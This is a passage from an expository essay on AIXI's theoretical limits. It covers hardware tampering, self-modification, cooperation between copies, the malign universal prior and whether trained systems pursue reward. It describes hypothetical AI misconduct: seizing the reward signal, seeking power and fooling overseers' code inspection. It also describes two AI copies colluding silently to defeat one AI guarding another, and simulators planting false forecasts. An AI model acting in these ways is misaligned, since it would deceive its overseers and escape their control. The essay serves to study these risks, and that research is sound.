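The left side is the expected reward of the recalculating agent in the real environment when somebody tampers with its actions. The right side is the expected reward of an ordinary, undamaged AIXI in the environment with the tampering built in. The theorem is stronger than the equation, because each sequence of percepts has the same probability in both cases. If μ and f are computable, then μ_f is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and the agent can learn about damage to its chip the same way it learns about anything else.

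In Wyeth's interpretation, the recalculating agent deals optimally with this kind of tampering. More exactly, it does as well as AIXI would in μ_f, though AIXI can do badly in a particular environment if it explores too little.

### How harmless tampering could teach caution

Suppose AIXI controls an arm that moves left or right. Moving right earns 0.5 and moving left earns nothing, so AIXI always chooses right. Engineers then hold a magnet against its chip, which makes the chip output "left" regardless of the calculation. AIXI sees the arm move left and receives no reward.

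One hypothesis, the detached hypothesis, is that the arm does what AIXI chooses 99% of the time, whatever happens to the chip. A second, the chip hypothesis, is the same except that a magnet on the chip forces the arm left, and crushing the chip forces it left permanently. If the program for the chip hypothesis is ten bits longer, that hypothesis starts with a probability of about 0.1%.

An AIXI that trusts its record believes that it chose left. The arm then had a 99% chance of moving left under the detached hypothesis and was certain to do so under the chip hypothesis, so each test multiplies the odds in favour of the chip hypothesis by only about 1.01. The recalculating version works out that it would have chosen right. What it saw had a probability of only 1% under the detached hypothesis and was certain under the chip hypothesis, so each test multiplies the odds by 100. For this version,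 the probability of the chip hypothesis rises to about 9% after one test, 91% after two and 99.9% after three.

Now the engineers hang an anvil over the chip and arrange for a leftward movement to release it. Suppose AIXI thinks that, if the detached hypothesis is true, there is a 5% chance that a crushed chip will raise its reward to 1 a step for ever, and that otherwise nothing will change. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and ignoring the arm's occasional slips, releasing the anvil is then worth

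$$0.99 \times (0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.5) \approx 0.52$$

Leaving the anvil alone is worth 0.5. If the chip hypothesis is true, the arm will be stuck on the left and releasing the anvil is worth 0. AIXI therefore releases the anvil only if it gives the chip hypothesis a probability below about 4%. After three tests, the version that trusts its record still gives the chip hypothesis a probability of about 0.1% and drops the anvil. It would need about 370 tests to leave the anvil alone. The recalculating version leaves it alone after a single test.

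This example depends heavily on the assumption that the chip hypothesis covers anvils as well as magnets. Wyeth expects this to hold for an agent that has learned a lot of physics, since the laws that explain what a magnet does to a chip also explain what an anvil does. A program in which magnets affect the chip but anvils don't would need an exception, which would make it longer.

The position of the magnet also matters. If the engineers had put it on the motor instead of the chip, AIXI's record would correctly show that it had chosen right, and both versions would have learned that magnets interfere with the arm. The anonymous researcher had similarly replied to Bensinger that an environment in which one action has the effect of another from step 718 onwards is just another computable environment. Wyeth's version extends this to interference that happens before the action enters the record.

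Wyeth thinks that while its chip works normally, an agent that learned how the chip works would be unlikely to conclude that physics decides everything and its choices make no difference. Predicting AIXI's choices from physics would be very hard, whereas the agent calculates them directly, so the hypothesis that its choices control the arm predicts better. When somebody interferes with the chip, that hypothesis starts to fail. The agent would therefore believe that its choices have effects in exactly the situations where they do.

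### Where the theorem stops

The theorem concerns altered actions, and an informal argument extends it to the anvil. Wyeth has not found a rigorous version of the opposite argument either, and notes that failing to prove that AIXI would protect itself does not prove that it would destroy itself.

The agent recalculates its choices from its percepts, so the theorem assumes that its memory of them is intact. Bensinger was especially concerned about damage to memory, since an agent that has forgotten being tampered with can't learn from it. Some memory damage could look to the agent like a strange environment, but the theorem does not cover damage that erases the evidence of tampering.

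The agent also needs protection while it learns. In Wyeth's proposal, engineers show it data about the outside world and interfere harmlessly with its chip before they connect it to anything powerful. An agent that met a real anvil on its first day could still destroy itself, as a small child might. Wyeth suspects that the agent can discover its dependence on hardware only by seeing its performance change, and that learning that computers exist might not be enough. He is unsure whether this would cause problems in practice.

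No physical machine could calculate AIXI's choices exactly, and the argument holds only for very good approximations. An approximation that gets more computing power will recalculate its past choices more accurately, and some of its old actions will then look like mistakes it would not have made. It might attribute these to tampering and conclude that more computing power prevents tampering, which would give it a reason to acquire more. Wyeth could not prove that this would happen, because the approximations may not converge steadily as computing power grows.

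## An agent that cannot represent itself: copies, source code and self-improvement

The anvil problem is only one consequence of leaving the agent out of the world it reasons about. Critics have also argued that AIXI would deal badly with a copy of itself or with anyone who can read its code, that it cannot plan its own improvement, and that it might conclude its actions have no effect. None of these failures requires broken hardware. Cole Wyeth has answered most of these criticisms, and now says that many are roughly correct but too informal to show exactly what goes wrong.

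### Playing against an exact copy

In 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to persuade Ben Goertzel that Goertzel wasn't ready to build a machine smarter than people. He used AIXI as a test case because its definition is complete, so nobody could answer a criticism by promising to add a feature later. He claimed that people can easily solve some physically realizable problems that AIXI cannot solve even in principle. Goertzel didn't believe it, and Shane Legg guessed that Yudkowsky meant puzzles about logical statements that can't be proved. Yudkowsky expected AIXItl, the computable variant, to do far better than people at those, and gave the Prisoner's Dilemma as his example instead.

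In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so the standard view in game theory is that rational players defect.

Yudkowsky thought this was wrong for two copies of the same program. They run the same calculation, so they will make the same choice, and the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each. In a message headed *Status of Superrationality* (2003), he called the principle the Golden Law. It holds that identical or sufficiently similar decision processes give identical or correlated outputs, so an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of the calculation wherever it takes place.

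The environment programs in AIXI's formula receive the agent's actions as input, and none of them is AIXI itself. AIXI therefore can't directly infer whether another machine's choices will match its own from knowing that they have the same design. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger concludes that two physically identical AIXIs could never fully understand each other.

AIXI could still cooperate for another reason. Each reward arrives after the action, so some of the programs AIXI considers make the other player's move depend on AIXI's own. Suppose AIXI gives probability w to a mirror hypothesis, under which the other player always makes the same move as AIXI, and that otherwise the other player's move is independent of AIXI's. Cooperating is better by 1 if the mirror hypothesis is true and worse by 1 if it isn't. AIXI therefore cooperates whenever w is above one half, without any theory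 of what it has in common with its opponent.

In a single game, AIXI has no data that could raise w. In a repeated game, two copies that have always defected are in the same position as the agent watching the box through a camera, because "it mirrors me" and "it always defects" have both predicted every round correctly. AIXI can test these hypotheses by cooperating once. If w is 0.1, the expected gain from the test is 0.1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and the expected loss is 0.9, so AIXI runs the test if γ is above about 0.89. A less patient AIXI, or one whose prior is heavily against the mirror hypothesis, could defect against its copy forever. Yudkowsky's objection is strong for a game played once, but "even in principle" is an overstatement for a game played many times.

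Yudkowsky feared that another superintelligence could exploit a machine with the wrong decision theory, perhaps by credibly threatening mutual destruction unless it paid a bribe. Wyeth replies that a machine clever enough to be worth exploiting could foresee this and either keep its code secret or design a successor that nobody can exploit.

He also tentatively suggests that predicting an agent usually requires simulating it. An agent that doesn't know whether it is the simulation would then behave as Yudkowsky recommends. This argument doesn't help with the copy, since neither player is simulating the other. It also fits AIXI poorly, because AIXI maximizes only the rewards on its own channel, and a simulated AIXI would have no reason to earn rewards for the real one.

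### Bargaining with someone who can read its code

Programs that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used provability logic to study a single round of the game between such programs. For example, a program can cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it.

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, built a game to show why AIXItl can't take part in this kind of bargaining. Two robots, Rob and Omega, stand on a small grid for five steps. Rob carries cargo worth $1 and Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega is willing to swap, but it can't simulate Rob's enormous program to check that Rob will keep the deal, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory. It trades only if they contain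 a simple program that will drop the cargo on the next step and then wait.

A short hand-written program wins this game, but AIXItl running on Rob's machine never does, however many times it plays, because it controls only what goes into Rob's output register. The problem is the "arg max" at the left of AIXI's formula, which selects only an action. A physical machine also affects the world through its code, heat and power use, and the formula treats none of these as a choice.

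Soares gives a more realistic example based on heat. Rob can exploit Omega only after a long computation, which would heat his machine, so Omega defects whenever it detects a rise in temperature. If Rob's machine stays cool, both can earn 2 a round. AIXItl works through a vast number of programs at every step, so its machine is always hot and it earns 1 a round.

Some readers replied that the fault lay in how Soares had connected AIXItl to the robot. One proposed a wrapper in which each of AIXItl's actions is a complete program. The machine saves a copy of itself, runs the program and restores the copy. AIXItl could then fill the eight registers as Omega demands, though a stricter Omega could also set conditions on the saved copy. If engineers instead let AIXItl overwrite its own code, it may stop being AIXItl after the first step, and Hutter's proofs would then not apply to it.

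Wyeth first argues that nobody could read AIXI's code, since AIXI is incomputable and has none, so the outcome depends on how engineers approximate it. He also thinks such situations almost never occur, and compares them to facing a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern, a test most people would also fail. As a remedy, he proposes a mental workspace, in which an inner approximation of AIXI chooses which thoughts an outer program runs and observes the results along with its ordinary percepts.

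The workspace would let the machine make a visible commitment, which would solve Soares's first game. The inner program would still run hot, so it would lose the second game unless it could also pause itself. Wyeth's claim that such cases are rare is more convincing for people than for software, because whoever runs a program can usually copy and inspect it. People overseeing an advanced AI might be in Omega's position. An AIXI-like machine would be less able than a self-modifying one to change its code, whether to win their trust or to fool their inspection.

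### Building a smarter successor

Soares's main complaint was that AIXI does not help us study an intelligence explosion, in which a machine repeatedly improves itself and each version is better at making the next. Such a machine would have to acquire computing power and drastically change its own design while keeping its goals stable. AIXI's formula assumes perfect choices at every later step, so AIXI has nothing to gain from better thinking. The formula also has no term for a future in which a different program chooses AIXI's actions.

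A participant in the discussion pointed out that some of AIXI's environment programs come close to representing self-modification. In these programs, AIXI's actions have no effect after a certain step, and another machine takes over its body. AIXI could plan for such a future by influencing the successor before the switch. But before the first switch, AIXI has no data that favour these programs over those in which it stays in control. It might learn which changes are harmful only by making one, when it could be too late to undo it. The successor also could never be AIXI itself, because it would have to be computable and AIXI is not.

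Wyeth accepts that the original model doesn't cover self-improvement. He doubts that safe self-improvement is the main obstacle to making AI safe, because even a modestly superhuman agent that shared human values would put people in a much better position. He would like someone to prove that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves, and to find the smallest change that would let them, because he wants to delay self-improvement. Since AIXI doesn't model self-improvement, it doesn't support arguments for a sudden jump in machine intelligence. Those arguments need evidence about real systems or another theory.

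Theories that do let a machine reason about its own code have a different problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine rewrites itself when it can prove the change is an improvement. In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) observed that before replacing its proof checker, the machine apparently has to prove that whatever the new checker accepts is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of the relevant kind can't prove this in general, even about its own proofs. Goertzel thought a weaker condition would be enough, that whatever the new checker accepts is either true or something the old one would also have accepted. This limits new errors, but the machine's conclusions could still be false because the old checker might be wrong.

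### Would AIXI decide that its actions don't matter?

Paul Christiano raised the opposite of the anvil problem. AIXI might learn physics, examine the computer it runs on, and conclude that the computer's circuits already determine everything the machine does. Its choices would then seem to change nothing. It would act on whatever far-fetched possibilities remained in which they mattered, and Christiano expected its behaviour to become erratic.

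Whether this could happen depends on what the environment programs have to predict. They receive AIXI's actions as input, so a program gains no weight by predicting them. Wyeth therefore expects a physical account of the chip to become useful only when somebody interferes with it.

The physical program doesn't need to specify where in the world AIXI's actions enter, which a defender of Christiano could count as a saving, but it must also reproduce everything the machine does. AIXI discards a program after one wrong prediction, and no computable program can predict an incomputable agent perfectly for ever. A large enough program could, however, exactly simulate a computable approximation of AIXI. AIXItl still has some protection, because a full simulation of it would exceed its own limits on program length and running time.

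Wyeth also argues that the despair would not change what AIXI does. Suppose AIXI gives a probability of 0.99 to programs in which its actions change nothing, and 0.01 to an ordinary program in which moving right earns 0.5 and moving left earns nothing. The first group adds the same amount to the value of both actions. Moving right is still better by 0.005, so AIXI moves right, as it would if it were certain its actions mattered.

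This works only if the ordinary program outweighs the others in which actions matter. If the 0.01 is instead split into 0.001 for the ordinary program and 0.009 for a strange one in which moving left earns 1 and moving right earns nothing, moving left is better by 0.0085, and AIXI follows the strange program. Christiano's worry therefore holds only if the physical account displaces ordinary hypotheses more than strange ones. Wyeth's point about free inputs is a good reason to expect that this wouldn't happen with AIXI itself.

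### From AIXI to embedded agency

AIXI does not model self-modification, and MIRI considered this enough reason to work on other models. Soares called AIXI a useful formal account of general intelligence, but thought simple models designed for studying self-modification would teach his colleagues more about building a safe machine.

Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed an early alternative in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They objected that earlier work on universal AI ignored real-world constraints, above all limited computing power. In their model, the environment stores the agent's code, runs it and can change it. The best agent is the program, within a length limit, that would do best if placed in the environment at the start. Code-reading, heat and self-modification are all ordinary events in the environment, so a program that satisfied Omega would score well.

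The drawback is that the definition identifies the best program without describing how that program learns or decides. Wyeth objects that once the policy is no longer the main thing being designed, it may make no sense to speak of an agent, only of a tool built for a task. Soares and his MIRI colleague Benja Fallenstein nevertheless studied a variant of this model.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) is the best-known statement of the wider programme. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts in. They write that AIXI is a good theoretical model of agents like Alexei. Emmy has no fixed channel separating her actions from everything else about her. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is also made of the same material as everything around her, so she can think about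 changing herself, but threats can also come from inside her. For example, while searching for a plan, she might create a smaller optimizer within herself that works toward a different goal.

Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into decision theory, models of the world, trust in successors and conflicts between her own parts. AIXI's definition avoids all four by assumption, so it can't show how a machine would handle them.

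Wyeth accepts that AIXI is dualistic, and thinks a naive implementation of it probably could not take control of the world. If he is right, the argument that AIXI would compete with people for energy doesn't apply to a literal AIXI-like program running on ordinary hardware. He finds this only mildly reassuring, since powerful systems might still automate the building of embedded successors. He also points out that standard language model training doesn't address embeddedness either, yet many people expect those models to become generally intelligent. He suspects that a small modification of AIXI would be enough to handle embeddedness.

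### Universal agents that can model one another

In 2015, researchers at MIRI used reflective oracles to define agents like AIXI that are included in their own class of hypotheses. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a given machine is more likely than not to output 1.

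The oracle gives a random answer when the probability it is asked about is exactly at the threshold. This avoids the paradox that seems to arise when a machine asks the oracle about itself and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle tells such a machine "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong.

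If AIXI and its environment programs can all use such an oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, and those hypotheses include environments that contain other agents like it. Its hypothesis class then gives the true situation some probability, which game theorists call a grain of truth, so its predictions along the path it takes can become accurate.

Reflective oracles improve an agent's predictions but don't by themselves lead to cooperation. An agent that correctly predicts its twin's move, and treats that move as fixed while choosing its own, still gains 1 by defecting. Reflective oracles also don't give the agent a new goal. They extend the arguments about power and reward to worlds with several such agents, where each must also take the others into account.

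Self-AIXI predicts its later choices from its past behaviour and picks the best action given that prediction, whereas AIXI assumes its later choices will be perfect. Suppose an agent can either take a sure 0.8 or enter a room with two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing. An AIXI that knows which button is worth 1 values the room at 1 and goes in. A Self-AIXI that is only 60% confident it will press the right button values the room at 0.6 and takes the 0.8.

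Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's estimates of the value of actions converge to AIXI's, and that it attains the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence. The two agents should therefore end up with similar incentives to seek power and control their reward. Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it still can't learn anything about a twin from what it learns about itself.

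*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues published in November 2025, joins these two sets of beliefs. Its agents consider whole universes, each containing the agent and its environment, and predict their own actions along with their percepts. An agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, which says to choose the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken.

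In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better if s is above three quarters. For an exact copy, s = 1, so the agent cooperates without needing to read the copy's code or to have met it before.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a universal prior over universes always implies some connection between an agent and its environment, because similar agents take fewer bits to describe together than unrelated ones. If a program for one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. The prior therefore gives a universe with two copies vastly more weight than one with two unrelated agents, before the agent has seen anything.

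Reflective oracles make it possible to construct universal agents whose hypotheses include the true universe, so the agents can predict each other while being predicted. Such agents provably converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is close to the best available given its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions nobody has tried, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that agents who start out defecting will discover that they could have cooperated. Like AIXI, the agents are incomputable.

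These agents still maximize their own reward, so they still have reasons to seize the reward signal, but whom they would cooperate with changes. Meulemans and colleagues mention AIs built from the same base model as one source of similarity, and present the resulting cooperation as an advantage. It could be a drawback for people who use one AI to guard another, because two copies might both decide to stay silent about a plan without exchanging a message that anyone could intercept. A person's choices probably match the machine's less closely than a copy's do, with s perhaps well below three quarters, and then the same calculation recommends defecting against the person.

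## Could the universal prior itself be hostile?

The arguments so far concern dangers from AIXI's goal or its lack of a model of itself. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that AIXI's predictions could be dangerous too. Some of the programs that carry the most weight in the universal prior might contain intelligent beings, who could use the prior's predictions to manipulate anyone relying on them. The alignment community calls this the malign prior argument. It would also apply to a machine that had no goals and only made forecasts by Solomonoff induction.

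### How a short program could contain schemers

The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) imagines someone using the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and reads off what the person types. Simulating the universe takes far more computation, but the program may be shorter, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than a room with a person in it. A third program might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

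A universe containing life may have a very short description. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules, yet it can produce complicated behaviour. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000, could specify the rules, a starting pattern that would eventually give rise to intelligent life, and a cell whose state serves as the program's output. He guesses that describing a situation in which people use the universal prior to make an important decision takes at least a million bytes. These figures are very rough, and the 16-byte estimate assumes the programming language in which the Game of Life is shortest.

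Beings in such a universe could work out its laws, notice that a short program generates it, and conclude that the program's output affects the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior. If they wanted influence in other universes, they could simulate people who use the prior and output exactly what those people's sensors record. Their program would keep its weight as long as the output was accurate. They could then output something false at an important moment, such as a forecast that leads people to build a machine that serves the simulators.

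Xu argues, against an obvious objection, that a program that predicts honestly and later lies need not be longer than one that is always honest. On Xu's account, the program describes only a universe, and the plan to deceive comes from beings who evolve there, so it adds no length.

### Comparing the lengths of the programs

How much influence the simulators would have depends on the length of their program. Cole Wyeth calls the universe where people make the prediction Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both universes have the same laws of physics, P. The shortest programs for the real and the simulated observer then have lengths of roughly

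$$L_{\text{real}} = K(P) + K(I_P \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the observer})$$

$$L_{\text{sim}} = K(P) + K(I_A \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the simulation})$$

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | P) is the extra length needed to produce x given P. I_P and I_A are the starting conditions of Predictoria and Adversaria. The pointer specifies where in the program's universe to find the data to output. Adversaria's computers add nothing to the program's length because they develop from I_A.

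The laws of physics cancel out. Suppose the starting conditions take 100 bits in each universe and the pointer to the real observer takes 500. The simulation then has about 1,000 times the weight of the real world if its pointer takes 490 bits, and about a thousandth of the weight if it takes 510. A 2% difference in the length of a pointer, which nobody can calculate, would therefore decide whether the predictor was almost sure that it was in a simulation or almost sure that it wasn't.

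Wyeth points out in the comments on his post that running a trillion simulations wouldn't multiply the weight by a trillion. Singling out one of them takes about 40 bits, and a trillion programs that are each 40 bits longer have about the same total weight as one program without the extra bits.

The simulators' advantage would have to come from a shorter pointer. An honest program has to pick out one camera on an inhabited planet from all the places where data could be read, including inside stars and dust clouds. The simulators only care about observers who make important decisions, so they would simulate little else. Xu guesses that they could ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, which would save them 20 to 30 bits. Focusing on the one decision in a thousand that matters would save another 10.

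### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth first called Christiano's argument weak. He thought that if a simulation was likely under the universal prior, with the evidence properly weighed, people should take that possibility seriously too, so this wouldn't be an attack. He also thought the simulators gained nothing from the pointer, since their program has to specify the same planet.

He came to find the argument plausible in April 2025, after conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University. His reason was that the universal prior gives no preference to hypotheses in which the observer is something that makes predictions. Anyone using a method of prediction knows that a brain or a computer is carrying it out, but an honest program still needs extra bits to specify that fact. The simulators' program needs almost none, because intelligent life fills their universe and looks for other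 intelligent life. AIXI's dualism could therefore make a far-fetched explanation of its observations look likely, as well as making it careless about damage to its own hardware.

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) says he thinks the part about Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing" and that a more general argument about simulations can replace it. If he is right, replacing the universal prior with another might not help. Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign "in practice".

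### Obstacles for the simulators

The simulators would first have to find out which part of their universe the program outputs. Michael Cohen argues in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that they can't, because their universe exists in the program's working memory and nothing there depends on what the program writes to its separate output. In his example, the simulators know everything about their program except its 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 10^38, and intelligence doesn't help them choose.

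Christiano replies that the simulators only need better odds than an ordinary camera on Earth, which nobody designed for a program to read. They could influence many possible outputs at once, for example by arranging matter in star-sized clumps or building a quadrillion cameras. The attempt would also require little from them, and a civilization that made it with a probability of only 1% would lose just 7 bits of weight. Comparing the simulators with a camera is right, because an honest program also has to find its data somewhere in a universe, but neither side of the debate can calculate the result.

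Wyeth lists other requirements. Adversaria has to be simple, and life has to evolve there fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. Civilizations with different aims might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu answers that the prior's weight falls so quickly with program length that a single simple universe could dominate any particular decision.

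A threat from the simulators can affect choices in Predictoria only if the people or machines there also work out what the simulators want. That would be very hard, because those people or machines would need to predict the history of a whole universe that they can't simulate. It is much less of an obstacle for an ideal predictor such as AIXI, which can run every program.

The simulation hypothesis also loses weight each time an expected intervention doesn't happen. Suppose it starts with odds of 100 to 1 in its favour and predicts a 50% chance of intervention at each important moment. After ten such moments without intervention, the odds are about 10 to 1 against it. If the predicted chance is only 1%, it takes about 460 moments to bring the odds down to even.

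Wei Dai suggested that the simulators could avoid this loss by abandoning a simulation once the moment for interference had passed and starting a new one from the current state of Predictoria. Wyeth answers that each program would then also have to specify when the interference happens. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. He concedes that fear of interference could still affect its decisions for many years, especially at important moments.

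Solomonoff's limit on prediction errors doesn't rule out an attack. For a world with a 1,000-bit program, the expected total squared error is below about 350, which allows hundreds of completely wrong forecasts, and the limit doesn't restrict when they occur. A commenter on Wyeth's post makes this point about programs that carefully time their false predictions.

Another suggestion there is to exclude programs that run for too long, which would rule out most simulated universes and probably the real one. But the remaining programs might include smaller predictors with goals of their own. Nobody has proved whether simulators control a large share of the universal prior.

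### A threat that AIXI never tests

Wyeth notes that threats from simulators could stay credible for longer than promises. AIXI finds out whether a promise is genuine by doing what the simulators ask, but if it always gives in to a threat, it never learns whether the threat was empty. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an empty threat can control AIXI indefinitely, and their proof doesn't involve simulators.

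Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers. It has learned that the left lever pays 0.1 a step. The right lever would pay 1 a step, but AIXI has never pulled it. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal prior and add a "hell" environment. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as AIXI pulls the left lever. If AIXI ever pulls the right one, it gets a reward of 0 then and at every later step. They give hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that pulling the right lever leads to hell. The normalized value of pulling it is then at most

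$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 \approx 0.0099$$

The left lever is worth 0.1, so AIXI pulls it forever. While it does, the hell hypothesis and the ordinary prior make the same predictions. AIXI is therefore still 99% sure of the hell hypothesis after a million steps, even though a single pull of the right lever would disprove it.

Patience makes the camera test worthwhile because AIXI gives up only a few steps of reward to run it. Patience doesn't make it worthwhile to try the right lever, because AIXI expects that loss to last forever. It would try the right lever only if the left lever's expected reward fell to about 0.01.

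Leike and Hutter call a universal prior dogmatic if it makes AIXI follow an arbitrary rule to avoid hell, meaning zero reward forever. The rule can be any computable policy that keeps the expected reward above ε. For example, AIXI could be stuck predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for some choice of the universal Turing machine U, a policy of doing nothing gets almost the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence score.

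Other universal Turing machines cause different failures. If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, one of them scrambles AIXI's actions so that every action looks equally good until that lifetime ends. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from acting at all.

### How contrived does the machine have to be?

Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but the dogmatic one needs only a small bias. With ε = 0.01, programs written for the ordinary machine need only about seven extra bits to run on it. Seven bits would raise the limit on Solomonoff induction's total squared error by about 2.4, whereas the AIXI in the example loses 0.9 reward per step forever.

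Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the method gave no stable answer. Requiring U to be easy to describe on some trusted machine would still leave someone to choose the trusted machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, whose results depend on the choice of machine.

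Wyeth doesn't see this as a defect. He thinks that the choice of machine builds in some knowledge about the world, and that an agent is right not to explore when it expects exploring to be harmful. If that expectation is wrong, people can correct it by giving AIXI data. A record of someone pulling the right lever and receiving a reward of 1 would rule out hell immediately. He now regards the malign prior argument as an unnecessarily complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration.

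Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. In Thompson sampling, it sometimes picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The agent with the levers would eventually act on the ordinary prior and could then discover the better lever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists this as a way to reduce the problem. But an agent that explores despite threats can also ignore real ones. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp, an exploring agent designed by Tor Lattimore, has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent could leave some of that risk to a mentor who knows more.

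### Which predictions about AIXI depend on the prior?

Some claims about AIXI hold for every choice of universal Turing machine U. For example, if AIXI is certain that only a brick on its reward button will bring the maximum reward forever, it will put the brick there, whatever prior it started with.

Claims about what AIXI will come to believe are less secure. According to the 2022 argument, an advanced agent will test whether its reward depends on the box or on the camera. With a dogmatic prior that makes hell the likely result of touching the camera, AIXI would never run that test, however patient it was. People could also use such a prior to make AIXI follow a safe policy if they could write the policy as a program and it earned enough reward, but they could then run the program without AIXI.

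Few people would choose a machine with a bias like this, so it may still be reasonable to predict that AIXI would run the test. But that prediction needs an argument about which machines are plausible, in addition to AIXI's definition.

The malign prior argument would create a larger problem, because it doesn't depend on an obviously strange universal machine. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 0.5 per step from ordinary work, and the simulators offer it 1 per step forever if it obeys them. If AIXI isn't in their simulation, obeying earns nothing, so it will obey whenever it thinks it is more likely than not to be in the simulation. What it does next depends on what the simulators want, which nobody can work out from AIXI's formula.

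## Do trained systems pursue reward as AIXI does?

AIXI would put a brick on its reward button, or obey simulators who offered it more reward, because its formula selects actions only to maximize reward. The neural networks that companies train contain no such formula, so whether they would act like AIXI depends on how training on reward shapes them. In 2022 Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems for Markov decision processes, argued that people who feared AIXI-like behaviour from trained systems had misunderstood what reward does.

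### Reward as an update signal

Turner's essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), is about what happens inside a network during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, a network with parameters θ chooses action a in situation s with probability π_θ(a | s). The training algorithm then changes the parameters by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

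Here R is the reward, α sets the step size, and the gradient ∇ is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. Reward only scales the change to the network's weights. The network doesn't have to observe R, predict it or pursue it.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to put a piece of trash in the can or leave it on the floor, and a person gives it a reward of 1 for tidying. If one parameter controls the choice and the learning rate α is 1, the first rewarded success raises the probability of tidying from 50% to about 62%, and the second raises it to about 71%. Suppose there is also a button that would give a reward of 100. If the robot has never pressed it, the button has not affected any update, so the robot has learned no inclination to press it. AIXI would press it as soon as its model of the world predicted the reward of 100.

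Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". In his account, each update strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to the rewarded action, which for this robot are about trash. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button more often, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, adds that the robot might still want to control the button so that nobody could change its goals. This would be ordinary instrumental power-seeking, and it would be just as unwelcome to the people in charge of the button.

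Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He expects trained agents to have at most a weak, secondary interest in reward. He accepts that AIXI is different, and writes that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. "Always" is too strong, since an AIXI that expects people to remove the brick keeps working. But Turner thinks AIXI's behavior doesn't matter in practice, because he knows of no real training process that approaches AIXI.

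### Does selecting for reward produce agents that want it?

Training favours networks that score well, but Turner argues that this need not produce networks that try to score well, just as evolution selected people for reproductive success without making it their main aim. Selection for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If agents earn reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that likes red objects scores exactly as well as one that likes reward, so selection by score can't favour one over the other.

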